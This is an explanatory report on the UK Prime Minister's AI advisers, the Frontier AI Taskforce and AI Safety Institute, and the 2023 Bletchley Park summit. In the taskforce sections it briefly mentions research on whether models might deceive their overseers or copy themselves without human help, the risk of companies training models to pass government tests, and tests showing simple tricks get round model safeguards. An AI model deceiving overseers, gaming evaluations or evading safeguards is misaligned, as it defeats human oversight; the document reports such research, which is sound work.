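# Prime Minister's AI advisers and summit envoys in the United Kingdom, 2023 to 2025

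## What posts did the Prime Minister's AI advisers hold?

Between 2023 and 2025, two British prime ministers, Rishi Sunak and Keir Starmer, gave leading jobs on artificial intelligence (AI) to people from outside the permanent civil service. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, chaired the Frontier AI Taskforce, a government team working on the most capable general-purpose models. The taskforce later became the AI Safety Institute (AISI). Matt Clifford, also an investor, and Jonathan Black, who had negotiated for Britain at G7 and G20 summits, prepared the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Henry de Zoete, an entrepreneur, advised Sunak on AI at 10 Downing Street. After Starmer's Labour government replaced Sunak's Conservative one in July 2024, Clifford wrote the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a set of 50 recommendations, and then advised on carrying it out. Jade Leung, the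 AISI's chief technology officer, became the Prime Minister's AI adviser in August 2025.

The advisers' posts differed in legal form more than their titles suggest. A post's legal form determines who may choose the holder, whether others can compete for it, and what the holder may do.

### No. 10, the Cabinet Office and DSIT

A British prime minister has authority over every department but, unlike a secretary of state, has no formal department to do the work. Will Tanner, a former deputy chief of staff in Downing Street, writes in *Oiling the machine* (Tanner, 2024) that prime ministers have historically lacked the resources to use their power directly. *Filling ‘the hole in the centre’* (Clement, 2024) describes how Harold Wilson tried to fix this in March 1974 by setting up the Policy Unit, a small group that develops and follows policy for the Prime Minister. Its first head, the academic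 Bernard Donoughue, recruited from outside the civil service, including from universities. Every later prime minister has kept the unit, staffing it with political appointees, civil servants or, often, both.

The Policy Unit is part of the Prime Minister's Office, known as No. 10, as are the private office and the press team. The Cabinet Office organises the meetings where ministers agree policy, helps resolve disputes between departments and writes the rules on appointments. No. 10 is technically part of the Cabinet Office, but the two run separately, according to *Cabinet Office* by the Institute for Government, a think tank that studies Whitehall.

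Most policy work happens in the departments. The department responsible for AI was the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which Sunak created in 2023. Dunlop writes in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination* that DSIT at first struggled to exert influence across government. It therefore had reason to welcome the Prime Minister's advisers, and the Prime Minister needed DSIT's staff and money. Most of the AI posts were tied to both the Prime Minister's office and DSIT. Andy Burnham, who succeeded Starmer in July 2026, broke up DSIT and moved AI strategy and the AISI to the centre of government, according to the government's fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes*.

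A small staff is one reason to borrow outsiders. Another is that No. 10's structure, location and staffing produce a "bunker mentality" that shuts out external expertise, according to Alex Thomas of the Institute for Government in *Burnham is right to create an Office of the Prime Minister*. That weakness would matter more than usual on a subject as technical and fast-moving as frontier AI.

### Three legal forms

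An outsider can advise a prime minister as a special adviser, a civil servant or a direct ministerial appointee. The Cabinet Office's *Guidance on Making Direct Ministerial Appointments* (2026) sets out the current rules for direct appointments and describes the other routes into government.

A special adviser is a temporary civil servant whom a minister picks personally, without a competition, though the Prime Minister must approve every choice. The Institute for Government's *How can ministers bring external support into departments?* notes that the state pays the salary and that the job ends when the minister leaves office. Special advisers follow their own Code of Conduct. They have no duty to be objective or impartial, so they can give party-political advice, but they have no direct power to take decisions or manage officials.

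Ordinary civil servants win their jobs on merit in a fair and open competition. The department employs and pays them, and the Civil Service Code requires them to act with integrity, honesty, objectivity and impartiality. Exceptions allow a department to hire people, including advisers, without this competition. It can make a temporary appointment of up to two years to meet an urgent or short-term need, or hire someone whose specialist skills it cannot find in the service. At director level and above, the Civil Service Commission, which regulates recruitment, must approve the exception. Ministers sometimes ask officials to use these exceptions on their behalf, according to the Institute for Government.

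Under a direct ministerial appointment, a minister chooses someone for a short, specific task, which may be to lead a review, champion a subject, represent the government or give expert advice. The minister must consult No. 10 first but need not hold a competition, and the independent Commissioner for Public Appointments has no say. Appointees are office holders without an employment contract. They are normally expected to work unpaid and claim expenses, although the department's most senior official, the Permanent Secretary, can agree to a fee. The code for board members of public bodies applies to them, as do the Seven Principles of Public Life. Terms usually last less than 18 months and can be extended by up to 18 more. Under the Cabinet Office's model letter, the minister can end the appointment at any time without notice.

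Direct appointees are not allowed to hold executive authority. They can advise the people who decide, while a senior civil servant acts as their sponsor and controls the budget. This is hard to reconcile with the government's announcement of Hogarth's job, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, in which ministers promised a team with the "agility and delegated authority" of the Covid-19 Vaccine Taskforce. *Direct appointments* (2022), the public policy then in force, barred ministers from delegating executive authority to a direct appointee, so the taskforce's civil servants must have held whatever authority it had.

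### Rules that changed along the way

The policy published in 2022 was only a few paragraphs long, and officials worked from internal notes. The government first published full guidance on 30 October 2025, as the Cabinet Office minister Nick Thomas-Symonds confirmed in a written answer to Parliament, copied in Parallel Parliament's *Ministers* (2025). By then Hogarth was near the end of his last term and Clifford had left. Clifford's appointments of July 2024 and January 2025 fell under the Cabinet Office's *Updated desk note* (2024).

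The 2026 guidance is stricter than the 2024 note in a few places. Under the 2024 note, officials considered possible conflicts before an appointment, but candidates formally declared their interests only after the minister had chosen them. The 2026 guidance requires the declaration before the minister chooses, and requires the Permanent Secretary to assess the risks. It also includes a warning to ministers, absent from the 2024 note, not to use direct appointments merely to save time or avoid a more open process.

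Departments must now also sort these roles into two tiers. Tier 1 covers roles that are high-profile, controversial or unusually close to ministerial decisions, and a senior official must interview the candidate about conflicts of interest and record the outcome. A Prime Minister's AI adviser would seem to qualify easily, but the public would probably not be told. In early 2026, Thomas-Symonds answered a parliamentary question about which tier applied to two other new advisers to the Prime Minister, on business and on energy. He replied that the government does not routinely comment on "individual HR matters", according to Parallel Parliament's *Hannah Bronwin and Victoria Buhler* (2026).

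### "Prime Minister's adviser" as a title

De Zoete's official title in Downing Street was Adviser to the Prime Minister and Deputy Prime Minister on Artificial Intelligence, according to the government biography *Henry De Zoete*. The post was a civil service position, according to Trendall (2026), in *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role*, and so came with the duty of impartiality. The title sounds like a special adviser's, a job de Zoete had held at the Department for Education a decade earlier, but "Prime Minister's adviser" is not a legal category. The AI post ended in July 2024, the month Sunak left office, according to the dates in the Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete*.

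Clifford's title from January 2025, Prime Minister's AI Opportunities Adviser, was similar but had a different legal status. The press release *Appointment of Matt Clifford CBE as the AI Opportunities Adviser* (2025) described an unpaid role reporting to both the Prime Minister and the technology secretary, but didn't name its legal form. Three days later, a parliamentary question asked whether Clifford was a direct ministerial appointee or an unpaid special adviser. The DSIT minister Feryal Clark answered that he had been "directly appointed" (Parallel Parliament, *Matt Clifford*, 2025).

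The cover page of *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* (2024) on the government's website describes Clifford as a direct appointee of the technology secretary. His title referred to the Prime Minister, to whom he reported, but the appointment was DSIT's. The technology secretary was therefore answerable to Parliament for it, and DSIT's Permanent Secretary agreed the conditions on Clifford's business interests.

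Advisers in other fields also held different kinds of post. Oli de Botton, the Prime Minister's Expert Adviser on Education and Skills, was a direct appointee like Clifford, but he was paid, according to a minister's answer to a question about the post in Parallel Parliament's *Prime Minister* (2025). The Director of Policy, Delivery and Innovation was a special adviser, according to an answer to a similar question in Parallel Parliament's *Prime Minister* (2025).

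The terms of Leung's appointment are still unclear. *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's AI adviser* (2025) gave her the same double reporting line as Clifford and split her time between No. 10 and the AISI, but did not state her pay or the legal form of her appointment. In December 2025 Ian Murray, a DSIT minister, gave Parliament a list of the department's direct appointees, which Parallel Parliament's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2025) reproduces. Leung is not on it. She already worked in DSIT, so the most likely explanation is that she remained on its staff. However, the list is weak evidence because it still showed Clifford in post more than four months after he left, misdated the start of his term by a year, and omitted both summit envoys and the first 20 months of Hogarth's chairmanship. The parliamentary question had asked for each person's pay,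 but Murray's answer contained no figures.

The table brings the posts together. "Not stated" means that the official announcements and registers cited in this section do not give the detail.

| Title | Holder | Start | End | Legal form | Reporting line | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser on setting up the taskforce | Matt Clifford | April 2023 | On the appointment of a chair | Not stated | Prime Minister and technology secretary | Not stated |
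| Chair of the taskforce, later of the AISI | Ian Hogarth | 12 June 2023 | 9 December 2025 | Direct ministerial appointment | Prime Minister and technology secretary | No official figure; apparently unpaid |
| Prime Minister's Representative to the AI Safety Summit | Matt Clifford | 1 August 2023 | 2 November 2023 | Not stated, but on DSIT's register of Clifford's appointments | Not stated beyond the title | Not stated |
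| Prime Minister's Representative to the AI Safety Summit | Jonathan Black | August 2023 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated beyond the title | Not stated |
| Adviser to the Prime Minister and Deputy Prime Minister on AI | Henry de Zoete | 2023 | July 2024 | Civil servant | Not stated beyond the title | Not stated |
| Lead Reviewer, AI Opportunities Action Plan | Matt Clifford | 22 July 2024 | 3 September 2024 | Direct ministerial appointment | Not stated; the technology secretary made the appointment | Unpaid |
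| Prime Minister's AI Opportunities Adviser | Matt Clifford | 13 January 2025 | End of July 2025 | Direct ministerial appointment | Prime Minister and technology secretary | Unpaid |
| Prime Minister's AI adviser | Jade Leung | August 2025 | Not stated | Not stated | Prime Minister and technology secretary | Not stated |

Clifford's dates come mostly from DSIT's register, *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests*. The register omits his 2023 advisory job, which appears in TechStory's copy of the government's announcement, *UK to build expert taskforce to adopt next generation of safe AI*. Clifford's last term was due to run until January 2026, but he left early and Leung replaced him, according to Markson's *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*. Clark confirmed in Parallel Parliament's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2024) that the lead reviewer was an unpaid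 direct appointee. The envoys' announcement, *Experts to lead AI Safety Summit preparations as new funding announced*, described their task and backgrounds but not their terms.

*Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* lists three consecutive terms for Hogarth and gives both 12 and 14 June 2023 as the start date. The terms total just under 30 months, within the 36 that the rules allow. The only source on pay is The Network Search's *Ian Hogarth*, an unofficial copy of what looks like his own profile, which describes the role of chair as part-time and unpaid.

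Officially, these posts required little time. Murray's list put Clifford's advisory role at one day a week and the review at four to eight days a month. Hogarth's final term came to ten days a year.

### The argument over appointing without competition

Few people who study Whitehall object in principle to appointing outsiders. The Institute for Government calls recruiting them "perfectly appropriate" and says the right ones make government more effective. Kate Bingham, who chaired the Vaccine Taskforce from 2020, is a standard example of a direct appointee. The Cabinet Office defends the flexible process by saying that such jobs are brief and usually have very few suitable candidates.

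That defence fits the envoy post better than the later advisory post. Clifford had three months between starting as envoy and the end of the summit, and a full competition could have taken much of that time. The one-year advisory post, created after the Action Plan was finished, was less urgent. The case for filling it directly rests on Clifford's knowledge of the plan, but ministers could have explained that reason in public and still invited other candidates.

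Critics worry about patronage and about how little outsiders can check. In November 2023 the Institute for Government warned that the wider appointments system "remains vulnerable to abuse" (Markson, 2023, *Public appointments system remains vulnerable to abuse and beset by delays*). It wants all ministerial appointments to be regulated, with a public explanation for any exception, such as a short-term unpaid role. Clifford's posts could therefore have been allowed under this reform, but a minister would have had to give reasons for them.

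Governments have been slow even to disclose direct appointments. In July 2023 Sunak's government promised that departments would publish yearly lists of them, but the Institute for Government later found that none had appeared. The 2026 guidance requires departments to post each appointment on a central website, with its terms of reference and any pay, unless they obtain an exemption. Enforcement looks weak. When asked about compliance in the House of Lords in January 2026, the minister replied that publication was a matter for individual departments, according to Parallel Parliament's *Public Appointments* (2026).

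Moving advisers into the civil service would not by itself end the secrecy. Thomas argues in *More transparency is needed to support impartial civil service appointments* that officials should disclose how and why they recruited someone, especially a person with political connections. When de Zoete returned to government in March 2026 as a part-time AI and investment adviser in DSIT, the department told Trendall that it had followed the recruitment rules, but would not give his hours, grade or salary, or say whether it had advertised the job. By contrast, DSIT published the dates and conditions of Clifford's appointment, along with his shareholdings, even though he was appointed through the less regulated route.

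## What did the chair of the Frontier AI Taskforce do?

Ian Hogarth became chair in June 2023 and spent the following months hiring researchers who could test the most capable AI models for dangers. When ministers set up the taskforce in April, its main purpose had been to help Britain build its own AI and use AI in public services.

### The plan of April 2023

Sunak and Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, launched the Foundation Model Taskforce on 24 April 2023 with an initial £100 million. Foundation models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are AI systems that learn from huge amounts of data and can then do many kinds of task. In the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt*, ministers said they would spend the money on infrastructure for these models and on buying AI for public services. They wanted "sovereign" capabilities, which broadly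 means AI under British control, and expected the first public service pilots within six months. The taskforce would also help decide how to spend about £900 million the Budget had set aside for research computing. The plan included safety from the start, largely because ministers thought people would not adopt AI they did not trust.

Ministers modelled the Frontier AI Taskforce on the Vaccine Taskforce of 2020, copying its expert chair from outside government, its direct line to the Prime Minister and its promise of speed. According to Tech Monitor, the Vaccine Taskforce could make decisions and investments faster than government normally allows. That design suited the April plan, which was about investing and buying, better than it suited the research team that the Frontier AI Taskforce became. A research team mostly needs people, and civil service pay was a bigger obstacle to hiring them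 than slow decisions.

Sunak's interest had shifted towards the risks of AI before Hogarth arrived. ChatGPT's release in late 2022 had raised doubts about whether Britain's light-touch approach to regulation was enough, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of that approach. In May 2023 Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street. He surprised them by asking why they had signed a statement comparing the risks from AI to those of pandemics and nuclear war, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). Each agreed to let the taskforce test new models before release, and Sunak announced these agreements in June.

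### A critic of the AI race takes the job

The government announced Hogarth's appointment on 18 June 2023. He had founded the start-up Songkick and the investment fund Plural, and had invested in more than 50 AI companies. He was also a public critic of the industry, and in a *Financial Times* essay that April he called on companies to slow their race towards "God-like" AI, which he thought could escape human control and even destroy humanity. He wanted them to spend more on safety research, cooperate with each other and accept some government oversight, according to Longreads' *We Must Slow Down the Race to God-Like AI* (2023).

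As chair, Hogarth said in a profile by TIME (2023) that the taskforce would put near-term risks first, such as AI coding tools that help hackers or models that make it easier to design dangerous pathogens. The essay's larger worry, loss of human control, was less prominent but stayed on the programme. It was one of four subjects that the team prepared to demonstrate at the Bletchley summit, alongside misuse, harm to society and unpredictable progress.

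On 12 September 2023, Hogarth told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that his instructions were to report to the Prime Minister and the technology secretary, and to build a research team quickly so that the government could work out what guardrails AI needed. He confirmed that the job was unpaid and came on top of his day job. His evidence was published as *Large language models* (2023).

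### Building the team

On the day of the announcement, Hogarth began recruiting with a Twitter thread asking AI specialists and safety researchers to get in touch through an online form. He described the £100 million as money for AI safety, although ministers had announced it in April as money for infrastructure and procurement.

He then published regular progress reports, which he compared to a start-up's updates to its investors. They are the fullest account of what the taskforce did, but Hogarth wrote them himself and also used them to advertise jobs. He measured success by the team's combined years of experience in frontier AI. He wrote in the Frontier AI Taskforce's first progress report (2023) that when he arrived, DSIT employed one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had three years of experience.

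| Date of report | Technical researchers | Combined years of experience | Partner organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 September 2023 | 10 (figure given to the Lords on 12 September) | Over 50 | 6 |
| 30 October 2023 | Not given | 150 | 11 |
| 5 February 2024 | 23 | 168 | Over 20 |
| May 2024 | Over 30 | Not given | Not given |

The team grew quickly for a government department, but growth slowed after the summit. Its combined experience tripled in the seven weeks before 30 October, then rose by only 18 years by January. Some of the early recruits were temporary. David Krueger, a Cambridge researcher who had helped to plan the research, returned to academic work after six months. Hogarth (2024) reported in *AI Safety Institute* that Rumman Chowdhury, an expert on the social harms of AI whom he had presented as a major hire in October, had stepped back by February. Others stayed and came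 to lead the organisation. Jade Leung joined from OpenAI in October 2023 and was chief technology officer by the following May. Geoffrey Irving, who had led a safety team at Google DeepMind, became a research director.

Combined experience reflects who the taskforce had recruited and indicates little about the quality of their work. It is relevant, though, to the problem Hogarth was trying to solve, which was that the government had almost nobody who could test a frontier model. His statements about how hard this was to fix don't quite agree. In the TIME profile he said that lower salaries had not put off many good researchers. A few days later he told the Lords that some recruits could earn ten times as much by staying in the private sector, and in the Frontier AI Taskforce's second progress report (2023) he called persuading leading researchers to join the hardest challenge so far.

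By September the taskforce also had an advisory board of seven. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, and Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI, sat with the director of the intelligence agency GCHQ and two of the government's senior national security advisers. The reasoning was that AI researchers who understood the models had rarely worked with officials who understood cyberattacks and biological weapons. The other members were Helen Stokes-Lampard, a family doctor, and Matt Clifford, who became vice-chair so that the taskforce and the summit team would coordinate.

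The Taskforce formed partnerships to fill gaps in its team's skills. ARC Evals, a non-profit, had already tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for the ability to copy themselves and adapt without human help. Trail of Bits, a security company, worked on cyber risks. The founders of the Collective Intelligence Project came on secondment to design tests of AI's effects on society. Apollo Research, which joined in October, studied whether models might deceive the people overseeing them.

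### Computing power and access to models

Testing a model thoroughly takes a lot of computing power. The taskforce first relied on 10DS, the data science team in No. 10, for computing infrastructure. It then helped DSIT and the University of Bristol launch Isambard-AI, a supercomputer that would give public researchers thousands of specialised chips. Isambard-AI had not been built when Hogarth reported on it in October, so it could not have helped with the research for the summit.

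Access to the companies' models was harder to get. In the September progress report, Hogarth wrote that the leading companies had committed to "deep model access". The promise Sunak had announced was only for "early or priority" access, and nobody had settled what that meant. When TIME asked Hogarth that summer what kind of access the government had, he declined to say. At the end of October, he said the taskforce was still working to secure access.

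TIME later attributed the problem to officials' request for the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system and the companies' most valuable property. The companies refused because giving weights to one government would encourage others to ask and make theft more likely. Officials then realised that they could run the tests they wanted by chatting with the models. They dropped the request and privately admitted that it had been a mistake.

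The two sides still had to agree on privacy, because the tests would run on the companies' own computers. A company that could watch the tests might train its model to pass them, so the companies agreed not to log the tests or require individual testers to identify themselves. In return, government testers kept classified information out of their questions. For example, they could test whether a model could help someone make a dangerous virus by asking it for equally detailed help with a harmless one.

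The arrangement led to tests, and in February 2024 Hogarth announced that testing before release had begun. By January 2025 the team had tested 16 models, at least three of them before public launch: Google's Gemini Ultra, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Hogarth's own part in the negotiations is unclear, since TIME describes the work of a small team in Downing Street and of unnamed officials. Access depended on the companies' goodwill, because no law required them to provide it.

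### What the chair could and could not decide

The taskforce was part of DSIT, and Hogarth did not control the £100 million. The department's Permanent Secretary, Sarah Munby, was its accounting officer, the official who answers to Parliament for how a department spends its money. The usual Treasury controls applied, and DSIT's ministers were accountable to Parliament for the taskforce. In UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), Donelan told MPs that the research team worked beside a team of civil servants, who were overseen by a senior official reporting to Munby.

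From September the civil servants had their own director, Ollie Ilott, who had run the domestic policy side of Sunak's private office. Hogarth praised Ilott's ability to recruit and shape strong teams. The appointment also gave the taskforce a second connection to Downing Street.

The chair therefore had less formal power than the phrase "delegated authority" implied in June, but plenty of influence. Hogarth personally helped hire the first researchers, chose how to measure progress and spoke for the taskforce in public. He also had a large say in its priorities. When the Lords asked why the taskforce was working on risks before opportunities, he said "we" had chosen to put national security first. The published documents do not separate his decisions from those of ministers and officials, so it is hard to be more exact about his role.

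At the same hearing, Baroness Harding objected that the advisory board had no ethicist and nobody from civil society, and that a team made up only of AI researchers would struggle to design guardrails. Hogarth asked for patience because he was 11 weeks into the job, and argued that a new organisation achieves nothing if it tries to do everything. Harding also remarked that £100 million would buy a lot of researchers. Hogarth said that most of the spending so far had gone on recruitment, but gave no breakdown.

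Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge who had sat on the government's AI Council, objected to the claim that the government had lacked expertise. He had been advising it for seven years. He and Hogarth disagreed partly because Hogarth was counting the department's employees, and Lawrence was an outside adviser. Lawrence's more serious point was that a central group of specialists can absorb technical knowledge quickly but has trouble spreading it to the rest of an institution. He wanted projects that worked closely with the staff who would use the technology, such as government call centre workers.

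### From building AI to testing it

Hogarth told the Lords that the focus on risk was "a sequencing challenge" and that work on AI's benefits would follow, but the taskforce never reached that work. The government had already renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce on 7 September 2023, to reflect its role in evaluating risk. The six months that ministers had allowed for the first public service pilots ended in October, but neither of the 2023 progress reports mentions a pilot.

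Sunak announced on 26 October that an AI Safety Institute would continue the taskforce's work, and the government launched it on 2 November, the last day of the summit. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) split the taskforce's work between the institute and DSIT. The institute took over safety research and testing, while finding uses for AI in the public sector and strengthening British AI, the taskforce's main aims in April, stayed with DSIT as ordinary policy work.

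The split made sense for the researchers, who could concentrate on one difficult task. It also meant that Hogarth would no longer lead the part of the original plan closest to his experience as an investor. The government returned to that part of the plan in 2024, when it asked Clifford to write the AI Opportunities Action Plan.

The new institute's functions were to test advanced AI systems, do basic research on AI safety, and share information among governments, companies and researchers. Ministers promised to fund it at the taskforce's 2024 to 2025 level every year until the end of the decade, as long as it could show that it still needed the money. It would also get priority access to the new public computing resource.

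The AISI's powers were limited from the beginning. It was not a regulator, would not declare any system "safe" and had no say over whether a company released a model. One reason for its caution was that, as Irving told TIME, the tests could find dangers but could not confidently rule them out. The institute also often kept its results private, which made it hard for outsiders to judge whether companies had acted on them. By October 2026, its lack of regulatory power had become a political issue. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) described the institute as "treading a delicate path" while calls for regulation grew louder.

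### The chair's role after November 2023

Hogarth stayed on as chair of the AISI, and the taskforce's board became its advisory board. The government said it would soon start recruiting a chief executive, but in January 2025 TIME still described Ilott as the institute's director. With Ilott as director and Leung as chief technology officer, the AISI had full-time leaders, and the chair had less to do.

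Hogarth wrote two more progress reports. In the AI Security Institute's *Our fourth progress report* (May 2024), he announced an office in San Francisco and the free release of Inspect, the institute's software for testing models. He also summarised tests showing that even basic tricks could get round the safeguards of publicly available models. Leung and Ilott wrote the review of the institute's first year in November 2024. Hogarth's last term required only ten days a year.

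The direct line to the Prime Minister continued after Hogarth's most active period, but through other people. It had mattered most under Sunak, who made AI safety a personal cause. In 2025 Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, became Starmer's AI adviser and the institute's regular link to No. 10. In September 2026, under Burnham, Leung became the institute's vice-chair and also security adviser to a new, separate AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

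The institute's directors can also approach the Prime Minister themselves, as the part-time chair could in 2023. Henry de Zoete, Sunak's former AI adviser, and Nate Burnikell were its directors in November 2026, when they wrote *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). No. 10 published the letter the next day.

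## What did the two summit envoys do, and what did the Bletchley Park summit agree?

The government named Matt Clifford and Jonathan Black as envoys on 10 August 2023, less than 12 weeks before the AI Safety Summit opened at Bletchley Park on 1 November. In that time, they and DSIT's officials persuaded the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, to agree to a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. A smaller group of governments and the leading AI companies also backed government testing of new models before release. The testing agreement was voluntary, and in September 2026 Anthropic launched a model without letting the AISI test it first.

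### An investor and a sherpa

Unlike most summits, this one needed agreement from companies as well as governments, because the companies owned the most capable models and decided who could test them. That probably explains why Clifford and Black were paired. Clifford ran Entrepreneur First, which helps people start technology companies. Black, the former G7 and G20 negotiator, or "sherpa", had also been deputy national security adviser, which was useful experience for a meeting about cyberattacks and biological weapons.

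Ministers asked the two men to bring countries, companies and experts together and to make sure the summit produced a shared approach to AI's risks. *Experts to lead AI Safety Summit preparations as new funding announced* described Clifford as one of the few people from the private sector to get a diplomatic job of this kind. Black was a civil servant on leave as a fellow at Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, and Clifford believed he would return to the fellowship after the summit.

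Clifford mentioned this on 8 November 2023, six days after the summit, when he and Emran Mian, a senior DSIT official, answered MPs' questions. The transcript, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), is the fullest public account of the envoys' work. But Clifford had an obvious interest in presenting the summit as a success, and he declined to describe the negotiations or what people had said in closed sessions. DSIT's register ends his appointment on 2 November, but he told MPs that his last day would be the 10th. He left the hearing to catch a train to France and hand over to the French negotiators.

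Clifford and Black both began talks with countries and AI companies in early September, according to the UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The evidence doesn't show a clear split in which Clifford dealt with companies and Black with governments, since Clifford told MPs about his own dealings with Washington, Brussels and Beijing. Donelan formally launched the talks and met civil society groups herself.

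DSIT's AI policy staff supported the envoys, and Mian said that the same officials had worked on the G7's AI negotiations. The Foreign Secretary, James Cleverly, publicly backed the envoys, but neither the announcement of their appointments nor Clifford's evidence mentions a specific task for the Foreign Office. No. 10 let the envoys act in the Prime Minister's name, and Sunak himself chaired the summit's most sensitive session.

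### From August to November

When the government announced the envoys, it had not said when the summit would be or who would attend, according to Reuters' *Britain appoints tech expert, diplomat to spearhead its AI summit* (2023). The law firm Akin reported that many people feared the summit would not happen on time, and its *UK "Global AI Summit" Update* (2023) listed other open questions, including who in government was in charge, what the summit was supposed to produce and whether China could come.

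By 19 September ministers had confirmed the summit's date and venue in a written statement to the UK Parliament (2023). The envoys had little time to prepare. Clifford told MPs that he had arrived in DSIT ten weeks before the hearing, which would put his arrival at the end of August, about nine weeks before the summit.

| Date in 2023 | Step |
|---|---|
| 10 August | The government announces the envoys |
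| 4 September | The government publishes five objectives for the summit |
| Early September | The envoys begin talks with countries and companies |
| 25 September | The government publishes an introduction explaining the summit's scope |
| 2 October | Clifford answers questions from the public on X, formerly Twitter |
| 11 to 25 October | The Alan Turing Institute, British Academy, techUK and Royal Society each hold a preparatory event |
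| 16 October | The government publishes the programme |
| 25 October | The government publishes a discussion paper on frontier AI's capabilities and risks |
| 27 October | The government publishes a guide to safety practices, and seven AI companies publish their safety policies |
| 31 October | The government publishes the list of organisations attending |
| 1 and 2 November | The summit takes place |

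The government encouraged Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI to publish their safety policies, as ministers explained in UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), and the companies did so before the summit began. This was a real result because outsiders could now compare what each company said it did about dangerous models.

The team gave the American government more attention than any other foreign government. Clifford said they spoke to the White House and the Department of Commerce weekly at first and then daily. He also spent a lot of time with the European Commission, which was then negotiating the EU's AI Act. He did "a lot of work" with the Chinese government and held some unofficial "track 2" talks with China. He didn't tell MPs which of these talks had involved travelling to other capitals.

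Clifford said the summit was arranged in a rush because he expected a large jump in AI capability soon after the autumn of 2023. OpenAI had finished GPT-4, the model behind the paid version of ChatGPT, in the summer of 2022, reportedly for about $60 million. He expected companies to release models in 2024 that had cost 10 to 100 times as much, and nobody, including the companies, could predict what those models would be able to do.

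### Writing the declaration

The government at first planned a narrow agenda. In September it said the summit would focus on two dangers: misuse, such as a terrorist using AI to plan a biological attack, and loss of control over advanced systems. It thought existing international bodies and national policies were better suited to dealing with bias, misinformation and job losses.

The final text was broader. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) opens with AI already in use in areas such as housing, employment and justice. The signatories called fairness, privacy, bias and human rights "critically important" before they turned to frontier AI. Connected by Data's *Data Policy Digest* (2023), a newsletter from a group that campaigns on how organisations use data, also noted this order. The envoys have not explained the change. Criticism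 in Britain may have contributed. The number of governments that had to sign may also have mattered, since many had no frontier AI companies and more reason to worry about the AI they were already importing.

Clifford said that even the meaning of "frontier AI" was contentious when the talks began. The countries agreed that the term covered highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day, and some specialised systems that could cause similar harm. They recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and named cybersecurity and biotechnology as particular concerns.

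The countries committed only to building a shared scientific understanding of the risks, developing their own policies in response, and meeting again in 2024. Clifford said the negotiators had to keep the text fairly general to include China. The text was not legally binding. When the Labour MP Dawn Butler asked whether it was, Clifford answered that it was a communiqué and not a treaty.

### China and the design of the two days

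The envoys solved the problem of China's participation by planning two kinds of meeting. On the first day, everyone discussed the risks and how to reduce them. The second day had two main tracks. Donelan chaired one for ministers from all the countries, including China, and Sunak chaired another on security and testing for "like-minded" governments and selected companies.

Some press reports suggested that China had refused to sign the testing agreement. Clifford told MPs there had been no disagreement, because the plan had never included China in that session. He presented this as mainly a question of jurisdiction, saying that each side would test its own AI companies because Chinese companies had no customers outside China and Western ones had none inside it.

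Jurisdiction was only part of the explanation. Clifford also said that the tests would be intrusive and that Britain did not cooperate broadly with China on security, which would have been reason enough to keep the two apart. The jurisdiction argument also does not cover open-source models, which people can download and run in any country. Aaron Bell, the Conservative MP who raised the subject, pointed out that the separation between the two markets could change.

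Still, the design worked in that China signed the declaration and backed the scientific report. Clifford considered this a large step because China ranked second in AI by most measures. He hoped that Chinese and Western testing standards would grow closer over time, but doubted that both would ever come under a single system.

### The hardest points

The committee's chair, Greg Clark, asked where agreement had been most difficult. Clifford named three subjects, and the summit settled none of them.

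He started with open-source models, which their makers release in full for anyone to use and change. Supporters argue that people should be able to see how powerful systems work, and that a few American companies should not control them. Opponents reply that nobody can take back a dangerous model after its release. The envoys invited Mistral, a French company that releases models this way, to represent the open-source side on the second day.

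Countries also disagreed over what "safety" should cover. Clifford thought it could legitimately include discrimination and unequal economic effects, although the summit had concentrated on catastrophic risks. He expected "fierce international debate" about this. When Clark pressed him, Clifford said he thought unacceptable bias counted as a safety risk.

The last subject was the gap between "AI makers" and "AI takers". Training the largest models might soon cost billions of dollars, and the companies able to pay were all in the United States, London or China. Clifford said that poorer countries' place in this market had come up often at the summit. Britain, the United States, Canada and the Gates Foundation helped fund an £80 million programme, announced there, to support responsible AI in Africa, but it did not change who could build frontier models.

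### Who signed what

Official accounts give different numbers of countries for the summit, partly because different groups agreed to different things. The declaration lists 28 countries, including Britain, plus the EU. The list of confirmed guests in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) gives the same total, with 27 governments besides Britain's, but it has New Zealand where the declaration has Chile. New Zealand joined the declaration only in October 2024. A later letter to Parliament from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology referred to 30 nations at Bletchley.

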